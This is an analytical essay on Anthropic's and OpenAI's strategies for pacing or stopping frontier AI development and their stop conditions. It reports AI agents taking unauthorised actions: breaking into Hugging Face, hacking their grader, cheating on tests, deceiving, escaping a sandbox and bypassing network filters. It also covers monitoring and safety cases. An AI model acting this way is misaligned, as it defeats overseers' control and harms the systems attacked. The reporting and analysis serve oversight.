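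Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot legitimately finish a task, and one without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, so the tests were too imprecise to show that the difference mattered. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake and that it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

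Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents largely fits the intermediate scenario. It found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what they had done, and it thinks current training methods can probably fix the specific failures. Two experiments support this. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In the other, adding more of the omitted kind of exercise to Mythos 5's training considerably reduced its biased reasoning.

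In the earlier table, a visible failure also favours the intermediate scenario. But these failures are visible partly by luck, because a configuration error and a search of old records revealed them. The planned tests had indicated that the model was roughly as well aligned as its predecessor. That should raise people's estimate of the probability that a badly flawed model would pass the tests. The evidence that newer models have improved has a similar weakness. Whenever they acted harmfully in the simulation, they first correctly stated that it was a simulation. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the lower figures apply to real systems.

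The configuration error does not explain every incident, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. OpenAI's models also attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer.

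### What the researchers believe

In 2023, Olah described the company's average view as close to a uniform prior over the scenarios. If the company could tell from its evidence which scenario it is in, its researchers should have started to agree by now.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, posting on LessWrong as evhub, 2025) is adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic. Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, and would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human, although it would be a close call. Hubinger is nonetheless very worried about future models, because of problems that are not easy to detect. The post uses a graph by Olah that compares the difficulty of AI safety with other problems, running from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to impossible. Hubinger would place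 AI safety at the easy end, and would not expect people to fail, if the whole task were to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect.

Two months later Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, published *Alignment is not solved*, with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". Leike starts by noting that labs had scaled up reinforcement learning enormously. Some theories of how alignment fails predicted that this would produce models that pursue their own goals and deceive people about them. The first heavily trained models looked worrying. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed a lot of deception. Leike thinks later models have done better, and takes this as a sign that alignment methods can keep up. Transformer points out that Leike also insists the problem has not yet been solved.

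Hubinger and Leike agree about today's models but disagree about how likely the models' good behaviour would be in the pessimistic scenario. Hubinger's position is close to the first test in the table, where good behaviour is nearly as probable in the pessimistic scenario as in the optimistic one. Leike's argument implies that it is less probable there, because in a pessimistic world the growth of reinforcement learning should already have caused visible trouble that training couldn't remove. If the chance of good behaviour in the pessimistic scenario is 0.4 instead of 0.9, the same observation gives the three scenarios probabilities of 51%, 27% and 22%. The pessimistic scenario then loses a third of its probability instead of becoming more likely, so two careful people can draw opposite conclusions from the same model.

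Leike's argument is good as far as it goes, because he identifies a prediction that could have come true and mostly hasn't. But he made it before the summer's incidents were discovered. The earliest took place in January 2026, the same month as his post, and nobody at Anthropic knew about it yet. By September the company was calling the robust alignment of extremely powerful models "an unsolved technical challenge". Christiano, who is outside the company, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Researchers have learned a lot about particular models from three years of evidence, but opinions about the underlying problem still vary widely.

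### Whether anything would count as the alarm

Critics suspect that Anthropic would not accept any evidence as grounds for sounding the alarm. The critic on LessWrong complained in 2023 that the company barely explained how the alarm would work, and later events partly support the complaint. When models broke into real systems, Anthropic first blamed a configuration error. When that explanation failed, it classed the behaviour as a severe form of problems it already knew about and expected to fix. Either explanation could have been right, and the second probably is. But a lab that separately assigns each new failure to the intermediate scenario will never conclude that it is in the pessimistic one, even if it is.

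The reply is that publishing such evidence is itself the alarm. On this view, a steady supply of findings that let other people judge the danger for themselves can serve as an alarm without a single announcement that safety is impossible. Anthropic has disclosed much that a company that only wanted to look safe would have kept quiet about. It called the incidents "valuable warning shots", released the transcript of the worst one, gave METR wide access to investigate, and cited its findings as a reason to support pacing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with disclosing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Some of it concerns Anthropic's own errors, such as letting its grading process put pressure on the models' written reasoning, which can make that reasoning less trustworthy as evidence.

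The disclosures have also had an effect. Critics base many of their arguments on documents Anthropic published, and Mother Jones describes METR's November report as the most influential new evidence behind growing alarm among people who worry about AI takeover.

The same report also shows a weakness in this reply, because Anthropic redacted the report's most important evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. That may be a responsible reason, since faster rivals are part of the danger, but it also means that a frontier lab can have the most reason to withhold the evidence most likely to alarm people. One sceptic of runaway progress found that the report was "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. METR could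 see the data only because Anthropic gave it access, an arrangement that Mother Jones considers far short of the independence expected of bank examiners.

Publication is also a weak alarm because Anthropic would publish in the intermediate scenario too. It has promised regular risk reports whatever they contain, and it would describe serious incidents whether it thought the underlying problem was hard or hopeless. A government that reads one of these documents learns that the models are dangerous in certain ways, but not whether Anthropic thinks that nobody should build the next model.

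## Anthropic's call to slow down without stopping

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and Part 2 on 30 November. Both call for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. By then Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment and its models had broken into real systems, so the essays are a good test of whether evidence can change the company's strategy.

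### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because of recursive self-improvement, which if unchecked could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

The second is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected an intruder in its data-processing systems, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the AI was being tested on its hacking ability when it used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* adds that OpenAI discovered only afterwards that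 its models had shared what amounted to a message board during months of training.

Amodei was most worried by how the agents behaved as a group. They attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack their grader. The damage was small, but he thinks a more capable swarm with similar flaws could have caused a catastrophe. He fears such a swarm could, within 6 to 12 months, use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wants every lab to act as if the incident had happened to it.

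The decision table now has three columns: build quickly, build more slowly, and don't build. Evidence from the summer's events persuaded Amodei that building more slowly is better than building quickly, but he still rejects the option of not building.

He also defends his earlier refusal to slow down. He says the pause that hundreds of people called for in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant extent, so studying their alignment, in his view, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument has some merit, because a pause in 2023 would have postponed capable agents without giving researchers any longer to study them once they arrived.

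But time has uses other than experiments. Amodei himself says that pacing would allow more public deliberation, which governments could have started in 2023. The comparison with bacteria also counts against Anthropic's March 2023 essay, which justified training frontier models largely by what safety researchers could learn from them. If researchers could learn so little about alignment from those models, the research case for building them was weaker at the time than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic could reasonably reply that researchers were developing methods for later models, but they could have developed many of those methods on models behind the frontier.

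### What Anthropic does alone

The September plan has three steps: labs let in outside evaluators, democratic governments and companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Part 2 turns this plan into an outline for US legislation. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on the rate of self-improvement, and pacing measures, which include a power to block models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards.

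Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law or for its rivals.

| Step | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants the law to require | Main cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Promises a team ongoing access like that of employees | The same at every frontier lab | Staff time, exposed trade secrets, embarrassing findings |
| Delayed training | Moves the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January | No dangerous training or deployment until safety catches up | Part of its lead |
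| Waiting period | Keeps a new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend | Two weeks' use of its best model in that research |

Evaluators inside the company could notice what Anthropic leaves out of its own reports. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission that, however long those reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent and notes that OpenAI then made it too. He adds that neither lab is giving evaluators everything an employee would see, because both have intellectual property to protect. Limiting access this way reduces the risk to that property but also gives up some of the benefit of having evaluators inside.

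The delay is the largest sacrifice of the three. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic wants the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

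A six-week delay is less impressive when compared with the speed of progress. METR estimated in November that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as before. If that is right, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks (46 × 2). Anthropic has delayed only one stage of one model, and its other work continues.

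Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic decides when the safety work is good enough to start. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the blog accepts that the delay is real. The delay holds back future products, but the blog also notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

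The 14-day wait is probably the step that requires the smallest sacrifice from Anthropic. It does not apply to alignment, security or other safety work, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models would take AI past the point where Anthropic could stop it. The waits would then add 6 × 14 = 84 days.

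The legal proposal would restrict the use of new models much more than the 14-day wait does. If a lab trains a model that advances the frontier every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capabilities research for about 16% of the time before its successor arrives, and the previous model can do the work in the meantime. A 60-day wait keeps it out for about 67% of that time, and a 90-day wait for all of it, so no model could help to build its immediate successor. Amodei accurately describes the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

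Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic had already stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. No rule required this, so the company's leaders will evidently pause some training when something alarms them enough.

### The promise to stop

Amodei argues against stopping for good. In Part 2, he says that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. After the third reason he adds, in parentheses, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe differently.

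This is the closest the essay comes to a stop condition, but Amodei doesn't say what evidence would change the company's belief, how strong that evidence would have to be, or who would judge it. Mowshowitz finds no explanation for why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he thinks he would notice if it couldn't and would then stop. The second gap matters more for the alarm chance, because a promise to act on a belief has no effect if the company never forms that belief.

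The condition is also much harder to meet than it sounds. Amodei would stop if he concluded that safe AI is *not possible*. Suppose Anthropic's leaders came to put the pessimistic scenario at 60%, the intermediate one at 25% and the optimistic one at 15%. In the earlier example with an alarm chance of 0.5, they should stop, because the pessimistic scenario is more than twice as likely as the intermediate one. But they would still see a 40% chance that AI can be made safe, so they could honestly say they believed it was possible, and carry on.

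The word "possible" in Amodei's condition also ignores the circumstances in which AI is built. A careful, unhurried world might be able to build AI safely while a company racing three or four rivals cannot. Someone who believed both of these things would have a strong reason to stop, but Amodei's condition would not call for it.

In 2023 Anthropic put the burden of proof on whoever thinks safety is achievable, but under the 2026 promise it continues building until it is convinced that safety is unachievable. A lab with weak evidence in both directions would hold back under the 2023 rule and build under the 2026 one.

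The old charge that nothing could count against the strategy therefore applies to Amodei's promise to stop. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary safety commitments that Anthropic and five other companies signed on 29 September, drew a similar complaint. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects that saying each company "should" do certain things is unfalsifiable, and recommends "will" or "shall" instead. Amodei's wording is firmer, since he says Anthropic *would* stop, but the promise takes effect only if the people who run the company change their private opinion, and nobody else can tell whether they have.

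Amodei could answer that the essays show him changing his mind in public and giving his reasons. He has done so about speed, which counts against the strongest version of the charge. It would count for more if he had said beforehand which events would make him slow down, or if he now said which further events would make him stop. He has made one forecast that could be used this way. If a swarm of agents turns out to be able to seize the internet by September 2027, his reasoning implies that capabilities have far outrun alignment.

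### A pause that includes everyone

Amodei gives three reasons against pausing, and only one of them, the danger from authoritarian states, would disappear if those states paused too. If he would support a pause that everyone joined, his case for building depends on what rivals do, and a credible offer from China to stop could overturn it. Otherwise, no such offer could change his mind, and critics should argue with him about the benefits of AI and the difficulty of alignment instead.

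Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer this directly, as the blogger Scott Alexander had asked. He presumes that Amodei would oppose a full pause even then, and wants him to say so if that is his view and defend it on its merits. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, faced nearly the same question in January 2026. In an exchange that Shapira quotes in *Special Report*, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and every country joined. Hassabis answered "I think so" and added that the coordination would be hard.

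Alexander started a wider argument that autumn about labs stopping alone. He opposes a strategy he named SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz summarises his case in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander thinks a global pause would be best and that people should work for it, but that it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to be ahead, so that they can use their lead to work on safety before less careful rivals catch up. He puts the overall chance of disaster at about 25%, and thinks a really good version of this fallback would work more than 90% of the time.

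Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the fallback is much the same as the openly nationalist case for racing. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he writes that both plans assume that powerful AI is dangerous and that "we are the good guys", and conclude that the good guys should accelerate. Amodei denies that this is Anthropic's plan, and writes that his strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he gives authoritarian states as a reason not to pause, so the two positions overlap more than he suggests.

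Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes an option between a six-week delay and stopping for good. A lab announces that it has stopped all frontier training and moves its staff to alignment and product work. If nobody else pauses, it resumes. Resuming limits the harm from a failed pause, which was the main argument against pausing in the earlier numerical example. In that example, a pause that raised the risk to 85% if everyone ignored it needed more than a 23% chance of working. If resuming in time kept that risk to 81%, a 13% chance would be enough.

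A conditional pause would also produce evidence, which nobody has yet, about whether rivals would follow. Irving concedes that the company would have to decide whether to resume based on ambiguous signs of what its rivals were doing, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. Amodei's six-week delay doesn't test whether rivals would follow, because he will extend it if the safety work is unfinished in January, regardless of how they react.

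SURA also asks individual employees to leave and say why. Mowshowitz thinks this obviously works as a way to raise the alarm, and The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* lists resignations among the causes of the industry's change of mood. One was by an Anthropic engineer, unnamed in the article, who put the chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of the decade above 10%. The notes to Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?* link to a resignation post by Jacob Coxon but don't describe it, so it is unclear whether Coxon is the same person. A resignation is decent evidence that someone with inside knowledge is sincerely worried, but weaker evidence of the size of the risk, since colleagues who saw the same things stayed.

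### Whether influence requires the lead

Amodei's main reason for keeping Anthropic at the frontier is the "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's responsible practices. They can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry. As an example of the copying, Amodei describes recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

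Mowshowitz likes this but says candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practice because they expect Anthropic to like the answer. Rivals would then overestimate the practice's importance. The evaluators are a better example, because outsiders can see that OpenAI made the same commitment after Anthropic did. But OpenAI had just had the worst incident of the year and might have let evaluators in anyway.

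A drawback of the race to the top is that being ahead also speeds up the field, as Amodei admits. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safer practices. Whether the safer practices are worth the added speed depends on how good the practices at the "top" are, and Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's woefully inadequate.

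In a footnote, Amodei concedes that, "contrary to a common assumption", the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic has to show that the *extra* influence from being first outweighs the *extra* acceleration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leading lets Anthropic cut the risk from its rivals by 5 points but adds 3 points by speeding everyone up, for a net reduction of 2. If a close second place cuts the risk by 4 points and adds only 1, the net reduction is 3, and second place is better. Amodei estimates neither the extra influence nor the extra acceleration. People who followed Anthropic in its early years thought it intended to stay slightly behind for this reason.

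In his other statements, he puts more weight on a company's position. In October he replied on X to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports that in this reply he said the strategy only works at the frontier. In the reply itself, which Mowshowitz reprints, he makes the slightly weaker claim that it is "hugely more effective" there. This is compatible with the footnote if a company loses most of its influence by dropping well behind the frontier and only a little by coming second.

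Someone at Anthropic apparently went further, saying after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". The comment appears in Calvin's list of complaints. Mowshowitz's version of the list attributes it to Anthropic without naming a speaker, so it may not be Amodei's own view. Amodei didn't disown it, though. According to Mowshowitz, he agreed that this and two other items on the list could have been handled better. Taken literally, the comment contradicts the footnote. It would also make slowing down nearly impossible to justify, because Anthropic would be unable to do safety work after any delay long enough for it to lose first place.

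### Money and the costs Anthropic has borne

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Part 2 appeared. The company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked version of the prospectus that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors.

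Critics disagree about whether profit leads Amodei to seek regulation or to avoid it. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at its extraordinary rate. The Tribune suspects an attempt to forestall tougher regulation. Both could be right if he wants rules strict enough to burden newcomers but mild enough for Anthropic to accept. But a charge of self-interest that fits either position has the same defect as the argument it attacks, and it needs evidence from the company's conduct.

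In the autumn, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that, according to Calvin, would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a lab's models. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as replying that the draft was not everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas in the pacing essay were too new to put into legal language. In Part 2, Amodei asks for a federal law that mainly sets a minimum standard and lets states go further in most areas. Anthropic's next draft bill will show whether its lobbyists are asking for the same thing.

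The share price is poor evidence of whether investors regarded the delay as a serious cost. The stock rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but investors could already read about the delay in the prospectus, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because the stock was joining MSCI's global indexes.

Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has repeatedly given up money for safety. In his reply to Calvin, he listed nine decisions from the past year. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but held back general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also applied biological filters so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against it, supported California's AI safety law SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, refused to sell to companies under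 Chinese control, and pledged 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

The list of sacrifices is good evidence that Anthropic is sincere, since a company that cared only about revenue would not have held back its best model for four months. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop, because each sacrifice left it at the frontier, where its strategy requires it to be. Calvin's own list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing custom chips, and heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call for pacing. Anthropic still has to pay for them, largely with revenue from models it has yet to train. A six-week delay is compatible with those plans, but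 stopping would mean abandoning them and telling investors who had just bought $81 billion of shares that the company would not build the products they had paid for.

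## OpenAI's argument from timelines and speed of progress

In February 2023, shortly before Anthropic's essay appeared, OpenAI made an argument of the same form with different scenarios. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the company's thinking in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman's scenarios differ in when AGI arrives and in how quickly much more powerful systems follow, which researchers call the takeoff speed. He preferred an early arrival and a slow takeoff, a preference that suits a company trying to build AGI soon. But part of his argument is a factual claim about computing power, so we can examine what happened to the strategy when OpenAI stopped acting on that claim.

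### Four combinations

Altman writes in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at OpenAI consider short timelines (AGI soon) and a slow takeoff the safest combination. A slow takeoff gives researchers more time to learn by experiment how to solve the safety problem, and society more time to adapt. He adds that short timelines seem to make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely.

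He gave no numbers, so the ones in the table are invented to show how the argument works. They give the risk of a catastrophe in each combination, ignoring any effect on coordination.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Early AGI | 15% | 50% |
| Late AGI | 10% | 45% |

Late AGI is 5 percentage points safer whether takeoff is slow or fast, because researchers have more years to prepare. Waiting could still be riskier overall, because a lab that hurries may make a slow takeoff more likely. Suppose the chance of a slow takeoff is 80% if AGI comes early and 50% if it comes late. The total risk is then 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 50% = 22% for early AGI and 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 45% = 27.5% for late AGI. Given the same risks for each scenario, hurrying is the better choice if it raises the chance of a slow takeoff from 50% to more than about 64%.

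Altman conflates two claims, though. If early AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely, that is a reason to hurry, but it doesn't make early and slow the safest of the four combinations, because a late, slow takeoff is just as slow. Early and slow would be safest only if coordination were much easier early on. This is plausible, since few companies can build frontier models now and more may be able to later. One reader of the LessWrong copy of the essay thought the idea was not crazy but would hold only if labs were really trying to coordinate, and said that the release of ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made coordination worse. Another pointed out that OpenAI had described postponing the release of GPT-4 to reduce acceleration, which is odd if early AGI is safer.

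### Compute overhang

Altman expected early AGI to bring a slower takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang", meaning less unused computing power that would let AI advance abruptly after a late breakthrough. The journalist Garrison Lovely explains in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that the longer AGI takes, the cheaper and more abundant computing power becomes, and developers can then use it to improve or enlarge the system.

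A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Lovely's post imagines investors ignoring AI for 20 years while the cost of computing halves every two to three years. Computing would become 256 times cheaper, so hardware that costs $7 trillion today would cost about $27 billion. Whoever then worked out how to build AGI could scale it up at once.

Readers of Altman's essay disagreed about whether early AGI would reduce the overhang. One reader objected that it might leave a larger overhang, because companies could still spend much more. If the first AGI used 1% of the computing power its developer could afford, the developer could scale it up a hundredfold soon afterwards. Another replied that Altman probably had in mind a delay after which AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader then distinguished ten years of steady research from a ten-year halt followed almost immediately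 by AGI. Developers who keep working use new chips as they arrive, so the overhang argument is mainly a reason not to halt research while chip-making continues, and a much weaker reason to hurry.

What makes AGI arrive early also matters. In the debate under Lovely's post, one commenter imagined a century of technical and economic progress happening overnight, so that AGI arrived the next day and takeoff lasted a day. If everyone on Earth instead hibernated for 20 years, the commenter argued, AGI would come later but takeoff would be no faster. The commenter concluded that anyone who thinks the world's limited stock of chips is what holds takeoff back should speed up almost anything except chip production. The argument Altman made in 2023 therefore implied that OpenAI should avoid rapidly increasing the supply of computing power.

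### The data centres

A year after the essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion for chip-making. Lovely doubted that he would get it, but calculated that even 1% would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-manufacturing equipment. He thought the plan would increase the overhang Altman claimed to worry about, and asked to hear from Altman if he had changed his mind. *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) quotes Altman as telling people they could help secure the collective future or "write Substacks about why we are going [to] fail", which doesn't address the concern about overhang.

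OpenAI later expanded its computing power enormously. Lovely later put the company's 2025 deals at up to $1.5 trillion. In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, a custom chip for running models. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) presents the chip as part of a long-term strategy and credits Altman with seeing "from the very beginning" that computing infrastructure would be important. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar describes OpenAI's compute strategy as one integrated system, from data centres to devices, because AI progress "compounds fastest" when all of it improves together. A company that wanted a slow takeoff would not normally choose its hardware strategy for that reason.

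OpenAI has given a reason for the spending other than safety. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that buying "huge amounts of compute" while revenue is relatively small looks weird, and attributes the purchases to a belief in universal prosperity. He wants everyone to have cheap AI with a lot of computing power, and new technology to drive the cost of infrastructure "way down". This may be a good reason to build data centres, but cheap, abundant computing power was the danger in the 2023 argument, and *Our principles* does not mention overhang.

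The best defence of the chips comes from a commenter who works on AI hardware and argues that chips create an overhang if they sit idle, but not if they go straight into AI clusters, because developers then learn about problems as they scale up. Chips designed for today's models may also be useless for a very different design. This would reconcile the data centres with the 2023 argument, at least if the breakthrough needs a new kind of hardware. Otherwise, busy chips can become an overhang too, because a data centre that serves chatbot users one month could run thousands of automated AI researchers the next.

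OpenAI could also give up the premise. According to The Decoder, the company now expects AGI to come through steady, incremental progress rather than one dramatic breakthrough. Without a sudden breakthrough, extra chips and waiting are both less dangerous, and overhang is no longer a reason to hurry. By the table's figures, if early and late AGI each have a 50% chance of a slow takeoff, the risk is 32.5% for early AGI and 27.5% for late AGI.

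OpenAI kept building quickly after at least the simplest version of its premise for doing so no longer held. One reader of the 2023 essay had suspected that Altman found the argument after choosing the strategy. The chips are some evidence of this, though a company can have several honest reasons for the same plan.

There are also signs that takeoff may not stay slow. In September, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's figures on how AI was speeding up the company's research. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, and several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because AI agents did much of that work. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. In 2023, Altman already expected takeoff to be fairly quick in its final stages and thought AGI developers would probably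 need to slow down together at "critical junctures". His essay doesn't specify a rate of acceleration at which such a juncture begins, which would have been a natural stop condition.

### Promises to change course

In a 2023 essay, Altman said that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment "could shift", and that OpenAI would then "significantly change" its plans for releasing models continuously. He didn't say how anyone would recognise the shift, and the statement didn't cover training. He also suggested that the most advanced developers may at some point need to limit growth in the computing power used for new models, and that there should be public standards for when to stop a training run. OpenAI had not yet written those standards.

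Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's essay to an imaginary ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a little harsh, since OpenAI was already treating the risks as existential in its planning, but in both cases the company would decide when the threat had become real.

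OpenAI's charter, which is older than the essay, is more specific. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The commitment depends on the other project's prospects and values, both of which OpenAI judges, and no discovery about how hard alignment is would trigger it. The charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

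OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities come closer to what Anthropic's pause commitment was meant to do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical", meaning it could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, also needs them during development. Under the framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

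According to the Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a Critical finding in cybersecurity halts OpenAI's development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The post objects that this rule specifies when OpenAI should stop but not when it may start again. The rule is circular unless OpenAI publishes the standard. The post's author found that other developers' frameworks give numbers for the capabilities that should force action, but hardly any for what would make it safe to resume.

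OpenAI had already faced such a decision. It withdrew an internal model that had got round its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and restored limited access weeks later. Before restoring access, it replayed some of the earlier misbehaviour with new monitoring and judged that everything the monitoring missed was low severity. The test was reasonable, but nobody outside OpenAI could compare the result with a pass mark chosen beforehand.

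### The August and September pauses

In August 2026, soon after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it sought more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. It also expanded its monitoring, which required roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

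Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The threshold therefore had an effect, even though OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra had crossed it. But some Astra training continued under stricter security, and OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework. The new rules may well be better, but both leading labs revised their main safety rules in the year when their models came close to triggering them. The cause of the August pause was fairly clear, but OpenAI didn't say how much evidence of alignment it would need to let the largest run proceed.

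The September pause is a better example of a stop condition. It followed the failure of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants use safety cases. OpenAI's safety case for one training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

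On 20 September an agent in that run found a gap in the network's filtering and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and done more security testing. It also decided never to resume training the model from that run.

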